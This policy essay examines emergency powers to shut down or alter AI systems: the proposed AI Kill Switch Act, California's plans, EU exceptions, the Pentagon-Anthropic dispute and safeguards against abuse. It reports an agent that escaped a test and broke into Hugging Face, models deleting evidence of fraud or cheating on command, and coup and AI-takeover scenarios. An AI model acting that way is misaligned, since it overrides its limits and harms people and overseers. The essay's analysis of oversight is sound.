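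On June 26 the government let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted users, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic chose to work with the government instead of going to court, which is understandable for a company that loses business every day its product is off. As a result, no judge has ruled on the order, and Commerce could claim the same power again.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

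Six weeks after the letter, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would give the government an explicit power to stop AI systems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The clauses described here come from the text dated July 13, ten days before the bill was introduced.

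The bill covers a company that offers an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if developing the system took more than $100 million worth of computing. The Secretary of Homeland Security, who can order a shutdown, must update these definitions every year and would therefore help determine which companies are subject to one.

#### Who decides, and when

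The Secretary decides whether to issue an order, acting through the director of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can block the order. The president can dismiss all these officials, much as Hindenburg could dismiss the chancellor whose signature he needed, so consultation would do little to restrain a president who wanted a system shut down.

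Before issuing an order, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside testing. Any of four events would qualify:

- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
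- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

An unintended goal is much easier to allege than deaths or losses, which investigators can count or estimate even if they argue about the cause. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files while trying to tidy them up is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The bill gives more serious examples, such as a system that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure or obtains its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) without permission, but it does not limit the definition to them. A Secretary looking for a pretext could probably find one at any large AI company. The main protection is that the order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the Secretary is also the first to judge whether it is.

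In other respects the trigger is too narrow. The Secretary cannot act on a warning that an incident is about to happen. The bill might not even cover the case its sponsors cite. Two days before they introduced it, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside an internal test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The government could reply that the test ended when the agent got out, but the bill also exempts "other structured testing" and does not define it.

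The bill probably would not have authorized the June order either, since a person getting past a model's safeguards is not one of the four incidents. But the bill would not change export control law, so a government that could not meet the new trigger could still send another letter under that law. South Africa's government did something similar when it used a disaster law with looser rules than the country's emergency clause.

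#### What an order may require

The bill lists four actions that an order may include: stopping the system from producing answers, ending users' access to it, suspending particular accounts or kinds of use, and shutting it down. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance, for example by inspection. Because the company has to keep the weights, it could later switch the same model back on.

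A different clause, about the technical abilities that the Secretary must consider requiring companies to have, contains a longer list of milder measures. They include slowing the system down, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. It is unclear whether the Secretary could order these in an emergency. An emergency order "may include" the four listed actions, which suggests that others are possible. But a company could argue that Congress deliberately left earlier versions out of the emergency clause, since it mentioned them in the other one.

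The answer matters because some of these measures do more than stop a system. Slowing a system down leaves it unchanged, and so does disconnecting it from a tool that runs code, because the company can reconnect the tool later. Retraining the model to refuse a whole category of questions would change it, although an official might describe both the disconnection and the retraining as restricting a capability.

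Reverting to an earlier version is a borderline case. An official who orders it cannot introduce anything unreviewed, because the company has presumably tested the old version, and the company can later switch back to the new one. But the order still changes the system people use. The old version may lack a later repair, and people who know how to get past its safeguards could do so again. The power to order a reversion is therefore safest when limited to versions that passed the company's checks and were not withdrawn for safety reasons.

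#### Challenging an order

A company that objects would have to obey first. The bill sets these deadlines, counted from the order:

1. Within 48 hours, the company may ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force.
2. Within five days of that request, the Secretary must answer. If no answer comes, the bill treats the silence as a refusal.
3. Within 60 days of the order, the company may ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it.

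Letting the order stand during the appeal makes sense if a system is attacking a power grid. The rule on silence is also useful because it stops the Secretary from keeping the company waiting indefinitely for a reply. But it lets the Secretary win the first appeal by ignoring it, up to a week after the order. The court has no deadline for its ruling. It could suspend the order in the meantime under general federal rules, but judges are often reluctant to do this when the government cites a threat to national security.

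After a hearing, the Secretary could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it violated an emergency order. At the maximum fine, a company that barely met the bill's revenue test would owe a year of that revenue after 25 days.

The bill sets no end date for orders and no rule for ending them. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and gives Congress no vote. Unless a court intervenes, the Secretary alone could keep a system off indefinitely.

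### California's version

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned recommendations on AI safety through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He asked officials whether it would be feasible and useful to require a "kill switch" for the most powerful models and to have an independent organization regularly check that it works. Four outside experts advised on the answer, which came out on November 18.

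The recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to prepare procedures for containing a dangerous model and have them verified. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

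H.R. 9917 does not require the government to give the company this first chance. California's approach makes the power harder to use on a pretext, because it is easier to check whether a company has acted than whether a model is pursuing the wrong goal. It could also cause delay, because a company might take a small step, say the problem is under control, and leave officials to argue about whether that amounts to refusing. A law could reduce the delay by giving the company a deadline, perhaps an hour for a system that is attacking others and a week for one that has only failed a test.

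California would also shorten the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. The shorter deadline may matter more than the details of the shutdown order. The federal bill gives companies 15 days. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the intrusion that reached Hugging Face went unchecked for four days. Under a 15-day rule, the government could first learn of such an intrusion more than a week after it ended.

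A separate recommendation would let the state cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Such a cap is closer to ordinary regulation than to an emergency power, since the state could impose it before anything had gone wrong.

### The argument over kill switches

Supporters argue that AI companies should not be the only ones who can decide when to stop a dangerous system. Lieu's office notes that the agents in the Hugging Face breach used exposed logins to get into at least four other services, which would have been a felony if a person had done it. A company may discover such a breach late, underestimate it, or hesitate to turn off a product that earns hundreds of millions of dollars. The people at risk are often outsiders, like Hugging Face's users, who have no say in the company's decision, but a public official is at least supposed to act for them.

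In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object that the proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would use the power, what they would shut off, and when this would be justified. They cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will "someday destroy humanity." Such widespread fear would make it easy to declare an emergency and unpopular to oppose one.

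H.R. 9917 specifies who decides, partly specifies what they may shut off, and is weakest on when they may act. Its list of incidents is still more precise than the trigger in another bill, the SAFE AI Act, whose outline would allow the government to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger." Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that neither this phrase nor California's "emergency" has a standard for what evidence would be enough.

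*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, raises a broader worry that fear of AI may get officials used to invoking emergency powers before there is an emergency. The June export order gives this some support, at least on Anthropic's account of how minor the weakness was. H.R. 9917 is less open to this objection because it requires an incident to have happened first, but with some kinds of AI failure the government might have to wait for the tenth death before acting.

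Security specialists also warn, in a CyberScoop commentary, that mandatory kill switches would create new weaknesses for attackers to exploit. The commentary compares the switches to the Clipper chip, a 1990s plan for encrypted phones that the US government could unlock. The comparison is not close for H.R. 9917, because the bill leaves the switch with the company, and an AI company can already turn off its own servers. The warning would be stronger against a remote switch that officials could operate, because anyone who stole the access codes could shut down every service that relied on the model.

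An order also might not work. Feldgoise and colleagues observe that the company that built the model may not control a given switch. Suspending an account may be enough to block a malicious customer, but stopping an agent that has copied itself elsewhere could require cooperation from cloud companies and network operators that the government must first identify. Under H.R. 9917, orders go only to the covered company.

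Cutting the electricity would not be a dependable substitute. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), finds that neither federal nor state officials have a lawful way to do it quickly. On two recent occasions when data centers lost their connection to the grid, backup power kept them running. Colgan and his colleagues think current proposals focus too much on who should order a shutdown and too little on how anyone would carry it out.

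### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals is law. The AI Kill Switch Act is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu said in November that Congress could pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. House Democrats have since elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, which should help the bill in the next Congress.

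Several competing bills would give the Commerce Department a similar power. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced the SAFE AI Act on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act would each create a new regulator in Commerce to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

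| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | In a House committee |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal government, with a new regulator in Commerce | "Serious and immediate danger" | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Federal government, with a new regulator in Commerce | Before release, by withholding approval | Introduced in the Senate |
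| FRONTIER Act, revised | Federal government, with a new regulator in Commerce | When it judges a model dangerous | Summary published November 19; original version in the House |
| California's recommendations | State officials | In an emergency, when the company will not act | No bill yet |

Under a stop power, a model stays available until officials order it off. The MONITOR Act would instead require a license, so a model would stay off the market if officials were slow or divided. They could block it by not deciding, without having to declare an emergency or prove any danger.

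The newer federal bills also leave more room for state laws. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would have overridden state laws. The three newer bills would not override stronger state laws, so a model could be subject to shutdown orders from both the federal government and California. Either government could then stop the model alone, but both would have to agree before it could run again.

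California legislators can introduce bills from December 7. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, has promised to work with them quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law."

### Permission to skip approval

Some emergency powers let people use an AI system sooner. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has two such exceptions, both mainly for the police and other public authorities.

Article 5 bans police from scanning public places with live facial recognition, except for a few purposes such as finding an abducted child or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. Even then, the country must have passed a law permitting it, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In a justified urgent case, the police may start without that approval as long as they request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete all the data and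 results. They may also start before registering the system in an EU database, but must register it without undue delay.

This is break-glass access with an outside reviewer and a deadline. But if the police use a match to find and question someone in the morning, deleting the match that evening doesn't undo the questioning. The article does forbid decisions based solely on the system's output if they seriously harm a person's legal position.

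Article 46 concerns high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. A company normally has to complete an assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it. For exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life, a national regulator may allow a particular system to be used for a limited time while the assessment continues. If there is no time to ask first, police and civil protection authorities may start using the system and request permission during or after the use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results.

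The exception postpones the paperwork but keeps the standards, since the regulator may give permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. The regulator must also tell the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within 15 days, the law treats the permission as justified. H.R. 9917 also favors the emergency measure when no one objects, although its measure switches systems off instead of permitting them.

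Unlike Article 5, Article 46 sets no 24-hour limit on the request, only a duty to avoid undue delay. Article 5 has applied since February 2025. Article 46 has little use until the high-risk rules to which it allows exceptions apply. Those rules were due to follow in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone most of them until as late as December 2027.

#### The Pentagon's waiver for autonomous weapons

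The AI Act does not cover military systems. In the United States, the main policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last thoroughly revised in January 2023. Many such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the military fields them. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

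All three must agree, so any one of them can block a weapon. In a case of "urgent military need," however, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, who outranks both under secretaries, can waive the review. Only one person then has to agree instead of three. The waiver does not cover the legal review, so lawyers must still examine whether the weapon complies with the laws of war.

This is a sensible requirement to keep, but lawyers don't assess whether a weapon works reliably. A weapon can be lawful in principle and still mistake an ambulance for a tank because nobody had time to test it in fog. The directive also doesn't require anyone outside the Pentagon to confirm the urgency, whereas Article 5 requires a judge to do so.

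#### Exceptions in companies' own rules

AI companies have written emergency exceptions for themselves. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs before release. If a competitor releases a model with comparably dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

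A rival's action triggers this clause, and OpenAI decides whether that has happened. If several companies had the same clause, one careless release could lead each of the others to relax its rules in turn. The promise to remain more protective than the rival would slow this process, but each new release would lower the standard for comparison.

The same framework has a fast track for dangers that develop suddenly, which speeds up the ordinary review without removing it. OpenAI's internal safety group handles the case urgently while its chair arranges an immediate response with the company's leaders. OpenAI has also said that a safety committee of its board can delay a release until the company has dealt with the committee's concerns.

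Anthropic used to promise that it would pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, no longer makes this promise unconditionally. The best argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone loses ground to competitors that carry on. But the change also shows that a self-imposed halt does little to bind a company that can rewrite its own policy.

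Anthropic builds a different kind of asymmetry into the model itself. In the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate efforts to pause or correct it, and to examine requests to unlock extra behavior more closely than requests to be careful. If the training worked as intended, somebody impersonating the company would therefore find it easier to make Claude more cautious than less cautious.

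### Orders to change a system

The clearest attempt by a government to make an AI company loosen its limits came from the Pentagon early in 2026. Anthropic supplied Claude to the American military under a contract worth up to $200 million, which ruled out its use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and in late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a few days to agree.

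He threatened to have the Pentagon either label Anthropic a "supply chain risk," which would bar it from defense work, or invoke the Defense Production Act. That law dates from the Korean War and lets the president make companies accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused the demand and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

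It is debatable whether this was an order to change the AI system or only the contract. Dropping the two restrictions would have changed what the military was allowed to ask without changing the model. But companies also train models to refuse some requests, so new terms alone might not have given the Pentagon what it wanted. The law firm Alston & Bird describes the dispute as being over modified safety configurations, which suggests a change to the AI system itself.

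The government never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so no court has decided whether the law could compel such a change. The answer may depend on what the government ordered. Requiring a company to sell an existing product to the military first is a familiar use of the law, but requiring it to retrain a model to remove its safeguards looks more like ordering a new product that the company has decided not to make.

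On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon then applied the supply chain label. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* notes that the government had historically reserved such measures for companies tied to foreign adversaries, such as Huawei. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

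Two federal courts reached different preliminary rulings. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the president's instruction and one of the two designations. She found that the government had probably been punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, which would violate the First Amendment. On April 8, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its suppliers during a war than to one company's financial losses. The rulings left Anthropic able to work with civilian agencies but shut out of Pentagon contracts. Rozenshtein reported in mid-June that the company was still fighting the designation in court.

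The appeals court in that case would also review shutdown orders under H.R. 9917. Its April decision does not bind it in a case about a different law, but the decision gives companies little reason to hope that the court would quickly suspend a shutdown order.

Governments can also order changes that make a system safer. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern that the model could harm people across the EU. The Pentagon, by contrast, demanded fewer restrictions and needed no such evaluation to do so.

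An official who can issue a stop order with no end date may not need a separate power to order changes. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic before the June letter to fix Fable's weakness or withdraw the model. Once the models were off, Anthropic worked to address the government's concerns, and the government let the models return in stages. The request may have been reasonable, but the same method would work for a change unrelated to safety, because the official who decides when a model comes back can also decide what the company must do first.

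## How emergency changes to AI systems could be abused, and how to limit them

Many people have to carry out an emergency order to a ministry or an army, and any of them can stall, ask for it in writing, or refuse. Changing an AI system takes far fewer people. The many copies of a model that a company runs at once all use the same weights and often the same instructions, so one edit can change what every copy does. If those copies have replaced the people who used to do the work, there may be nobody left to object.

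### The changes to Grok's instructions

Early on May 14, 2025, someone changed the instructions for how Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users of the social network X. People who asked about everyday subjects, such as business software, then got unprompted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence behind it. The next day xAI called the edit unauthorized and acknowledged that someone had circumvented its review process, according to VentureBeat. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. It did not say who had made the edit or how. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident that February.

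Both cases show that insiders can skip a review when the software accepts unreviewed changes. Neither was an abuse of emergency power, since nobody claimed an emergency, but limits on an emergency route achieve little if insiders can bypass the ordinary review so easily.

How well review prevents abuse also depends on who controls it. In July 2025, xAI itself told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and users complained of a tilt to the right, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025). A reviewer who answers to the people who want a change will probably approve it.

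### Would an AI system refuse?

People often refuse dishonest orders, even when obeying pays. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had participants report die rolls and paid more for higher numbers. Some participants wrote instructions for a person or an AI model to report for them. When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, about half of the human agents refused, while the AI models overwhelmingly complied. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* puts full compliance among the human agents at only 25 to 40 percent. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Explicit prohibitions reduced their cheating but usually did not eliminate it.

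Delegating to a machine also made people more willing to cheat. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only about 15 percent were honest when they set a machine's goal on a dial running from accuracy to profit. An official could likewise tell an AI system to "restore order" without saying what that might involve.

In another experiment, *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau and Fung (2026) tested whether 16 models would protect a record while managing a fictional company's messages. An employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to meet the chief executive in the basement, and then writes that he is trapped there and bleeding. The chief executive tells the model to delete the employee's messages. The models deleted evidence in 105 of 160 runs, with ten runs per model. Seven models did so every time. Two versions of Claude, along with OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2,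 never did, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs. The setup encouraged obedience by telling the models to follow the chief executive and protect profits, and some models may have recognized it as a test. Even so, a company that lets AI agents manage its logs should not count on them to refuse an order to erase a log.

Some recent models resist overt requests well. In March 2026, Hall tested five leading models for *The Dictatorship Eval*, using 138 requests for help with authoritarian projects such as mass surveillance. Claude and GPT refused every direct request, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80 percent. But all five nearly always helped when the request was a routine edit to software that plainly served such a project. AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet compared their scores with human ratings at the time.

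Hall also sets out the case against expecting models to refuse. A request to "streamline content moderation" could be ordinary administration or censorship, and a model that cannot see the context may, by refusing, put a private company's judgment above an elected government's. A more basic problem for emergency powers is that Hall's test cannot measure what a company's leaders could do by changing the model itself. Since an update can remove a model's tendency to refuse, a board should rely mainly on controlling updates.

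### How AI could help a small group seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the worst outcome in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. The report argues that advanced AI could remove this need in three ways:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only them.
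- An executive at an AI company could build systems that appear to serve everyone but are secretly loyal to him. Those systems could pass the loyalty on to the models they help design.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

Davidson and his coauthors expect public pressure for government AI to obey both the government's leaders and the law. But they warn that a war, pandemic or natural disaster could lead a head of state to deploy AI quickly under emergency powers, with little oversight.

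In AXRP's *46* (2025), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if a tenth of an army's AI systems were loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that military coups succeed by convincing soldiers that everyone else has already accepted the new rulers. Designing AI to stop when the law is unclear could therefore sometimes help the plotter.

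The argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power. The systems of April 2025 were well short of that. The first two routes also depend on governments and armies using such AI widely. The argument does not depend on one company dominating AI, although that would raise the risk. Nor does it depend on developers knowing how to make AI reliably do what they want. If developers don't know how, a plotter might seize power using AI systems that later take it for themselves.

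The scenarios are invented. Davidson considers a coup by an AI company more speculative than one by a head of state, and he finds it much less clear that exclusive access would be enough without loyal AI in the armed forces.

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that even the AI of 2025 could concentrate power in the American presidency. He thinks the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional" (quoted in a reply in Lawfare), because no one person can supervise 400 agencies. South Korea is a partial counterexample to this claim because a constitutional vote ended martial law there, though the soldiers' hesitation helped. Federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, about half of them deployed or in trials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*.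 This count shows how quickly AI is spreading through the government, but not how often it replaces someone who could have refused an order.

#### Objections to the coup argument

Officials are not always right to refuse orders. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* says that helping an elected president carry out his program has real benefits, and that reasonable people disagree about how much a slow bureaucracy should check him.

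A second objection is that a leader strong enough to attempt a coup could first remove the safeguards against one. The report concedes that this is true of many safeguards, but replies that some, such as the terms of a contract with an AI company, can't be changed without another party's consent. It also argues that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. That seems fair, but an emergency is that kind of opportunity.

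In *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of the report, one commenter argued that preventing human coups could backfire. Suppose a coup that led to rule by a small group would destroy a tenth of the future's value, but would prevent AI from seizing power for itself, which would destroy all of it. The coup would then be the lesser evil whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10 percent. The reply was that a coup would make an AI takeover more likely, because its leader would have to trust AI with enormous power and could not easily use people to keep it in check, since most would oppose him. Many of the proposed safeguards, such as audits for hidden goals and protection against tampering, reduce both risks. The reply is more convincing for limits on emergency changes, because an unreviewed change is dangerous whether a person or an AI system is behind it.

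### Five ways to abuse an emergency

#### A false or exaggerated emergency

Suppose a company's leaders want to loosen a safeguard that their board would defend. Their own security team reports an attack that only a quick change can stop. The leaders withhold the evidence, saying that publishing it would help the attacker, and ask for emergency powers within the hour. By the time an outsider sees the evidence, the change is in use.

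A government could do the same on a larger scale. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state uses AI to attack his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. Rozenshtein adds that a president's own AI systems might soon decide what counts as an emergency.

The best protection is to let an emergency declaration authorize only a pause. Extending the pause should require evidence from a source that the people declaring the emergency do not control, such as an auditor who can read the logs directly.

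This limit fails if the leaders have staged or provoked a real attack, because an honest auditor will confirm the attack. It also fails if the auditor's monitoring relies on the same AI model as the company's, since both may make the same mistake. And the pause itself would be enough for a plotter who only needs other people's systems to do nothing.

#### A pause that grows into a change

A pause can begin with a genuine fault and still end in a change that nobody properly approved:

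1. Officials or executives switch the system off because of the fault.
2. People who depend on the system demand its return.
3. Whoever can end the pause asks for a repair, and then for other changes as well.
4. The system comes back altered, without a separate vote on the extra changes.

H.R. 9917, which sets no end date for shutdown orders, would leave room for this.

A board can prevent it by requiring the system to come back exactly as it was, apart from changes that the ordinary body has approved. Forethought suggests checking this with a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code computed from its weights that changes if the weights change even slightly. Several organizations can keep copies of the original code and compare them with the system's current code before it restarts.

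A fingerprint of the weights would have missed the change to Grok, which altered only the instructions. The check therefore also has to cover the instructions, the filters and the tools the model can use. Some of these, such as a list of blocked accounts, change every day, so the board must decide in advance which parts to freeze. Even with a fingerprint, trustees may still approve a bad change because they are desperate to get the service back.

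#### A temporary fix that nobody reviews

This abuse can start without bad intent. For example, engineers might begin recording every user's conversations during an attack to find the intruder. When the attack ends, they move on to other work. Other software comes to depend on the recordings, and after a few months it seems safer to keep recording. Then an executive realizes that the recordings could also be used to identify the company's critics.

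Rozenshtein describes this problem at the national level. In his example, an attack on the power grid is over in 48 hours, but the surveillance it prompted never ends. He says each emergency also leaves behind tools that can be used in the next. When he spoke, the United States had more than 40 continuing national emergencies.

Every emergency fix should expire automatically unless the ordinary body adopts it. The end date should be built into the software, because people forget dates recorded only in meeting minutes. In the Ronin theft, the attacker used a permission that was meant to be temporary but had never been revoked.

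Automatic expiry has two weaknesses. If the fix closed a security hole, its expiry will reopen the hole, so a cautious board may keep renewing it without much thought. Expiry also cannot undo what people have already done with the fix. If the company trains its next model on the recordings, or uses a temporarily altered model to help build a new one, the effects can outlast the fix. A board should therefore forbid the company from using emergency data or emergency versions of a model for training, though this may occasionally delay useful research.

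#### Removing the reviewers

Careful reviewers take time, which makes them easy to blame in an emergency. A leader can accuse them of delay or of leaking secrets, suspend them, and replace them with allies or an AI system he controls. The new reviewers then confirm that the emergency is real and approve what he does next. The Nazis similarly had opposing deputies arrested before the vote on the Enabling Act.

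A leader could use concern about coups as a pretext to put his own allies in charge of overseeing AI companies, a scenario one participant in the online discussion imagined.

To guard against abuse, emergency powers should not allow anyone to change who the reviewers are, how many must agree, or how absent reviewers are counted. Someone outside the organization should appoint replacement reviewers by the ordinary procedure.

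A leader who cannot remove reviewers could still take away their staff, computing power or access to the model, so the rules should state what reviewers are entitled to see and use. Banning removals during an emergency also means that a reviewer who really is working for an attacker keeps his vote until the emergency is over. A board of nine can usually tolerate one such member, but an organization with a single auditor cannot, which is a good reason to have at least two.

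#### Exclusive access for security reasons

After a theft or a near miss, a company may sensibly restrict its most dangerous model to fewer people. Its executives may then demand unmonitored access, arguing that monitoring slows them down or creates legal risks. A head of state could demand the same access for national security. Before long, nobody else can tell what the model can do or what these leaders are using it for. If the government also classifies the model's use, it becomes what the law professor Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box", an AI system that even its makers cannot fully explain, hidden by official secrecy.

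Forethought recommends sharing dangerous abilities among several trusted groups, such as auditors, board members and legislators from different parties, and recording how everyone uses them. It also suggests requiring several people's permission to use a model without safeguards.

Whether giving more people access leads to more leaks depends on whether each person can act alone. Suppose each person with access has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking or misusing the model.

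| Who can use the model | Chance of a leak or misuse |
|---|---|
| One person | 1% |
| Any one of ten people | 9.6% |
| Any two of ten people, acting together | 0.4% |

Giving ten people access that each can use alone is nearly ten times as risky as giving it to one person. Requiring two of the ten to act together is safer than either arrangement.

The advantage disappears if all ten depend on the leader who chose them, because two people who take orders from the same boss offer little more protection than one. Outside bodies should therefore choose some of the ten. The company still needs strong security, because a hacker who can impersonate two of them would get in.

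### An emergency procedure for the nine trustees

The trustees can combine these limits in one procedure that follows Mushkani by requiring broader approval for longer pauses and allowing only fallbacks that engineers have already tested.

| Action | Votes needed | How long it lasts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the system | 2 | 72 hours | A second pause within 90 days takes three votes, and later ones take five |
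| Extend a pause | 5 | Up to 30 days at a time | The trustees publish their reasons |
| Restore an earlier version | 5 | Up to 30 days at a time | The version is on an approved list |
| End an emergency action early | 5 | Not applicable | The system returns exactly as it was |
| Repair or otherwise change the system | 7 | Until the trustees change it again | No emergency shortcut |
| Remove a safeguard, or alter the rules or membership | 7 | Until the trustees change it again | Not during a pause or restoration |
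| Alter or delete logs | Not allowed | Not applicable | An outside auditor keeps the logs |

If nobody renews a pause or restoration, it ends automatically and the system returns to the last version that seven trustees approved. Beanstalk's emergency vote could carry out any proposal, but this procedure lets five trustees only keep the current system, restore an approved older one or pause the system.

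If five trustees could restore a version that predates a safeguard, they could remove that safeguard without the seven votes normally needed. So whenever the trustees add a safeguard, every version without it comes off the list of approved versions. Right after a major safety improvement, there may be no earlier version to restore until engineers have added the new safeguard to one and tested it.

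The Grok incidents suggest that the procedure should be enforced in software as well as on paper. The company's servers should load only versions that enough trustees have digitally signed. The auditor should hold the fingerprints and check the running system against them. But the company owns the servers, and its leaders could order staff to bypass the signature check. The auditor might detect this but could not prevent it without help from employees, a court or the government.

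#### A real attack

Suppose an intruder is copying patient records at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and each of the nine trustees has a 50 percent chance of answering the phone. The chance of reaching at least two trustees is 98 percent, compared with 50 percent for at least five and 9 percent for at least seven. Two trustees answer and pause the system.

They now have until 3 a.m. on Wednesday to find three more trustees. The intruder got in through a fault in a recent update, so on Monday five trustees restore the version that preceded it, and clinics can use the system again. A week later, seven approve a permanent repair. The procedure has worked, although the trustees can't retrieve the records that the intruder copied in the first few minutes.

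If only four trustees could be found by Wednesday, the system would be about to restart with the fault still in it. Any three of them could then start a second pause, giving them another 72 hours to find a fifth.

#### A false alarm

At 6 p.m. on a Friday, the monitoring screen shows a leak, and two trustees pause the system. By the next morning, engineers have traced the fault to the screen. Five trustees end the pause at 9 a.m., and the system restarts unchanged. Clinics have been without it for 15 hours. If five trustees could not be found, the system would restart automatically on Monday evening.

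Two trustees who raised false alarms on purpose could start about four pauses a year, for a total of 12 days. The rest of the board would have to decide whether to remove them, which takes seven votes.

#### A hostile group of five

Five hostile trustees can keep the system off by renewing the pause every 30 days, or hold it at an older version. Under the ordinary rule, they could do neither and could only block changes. Based on the earlier odds, an attacker has about a 1-in-1,100 chance of controlling at least five trustees. A drawback of the procedure is that it lets such an attacker deny people the service.

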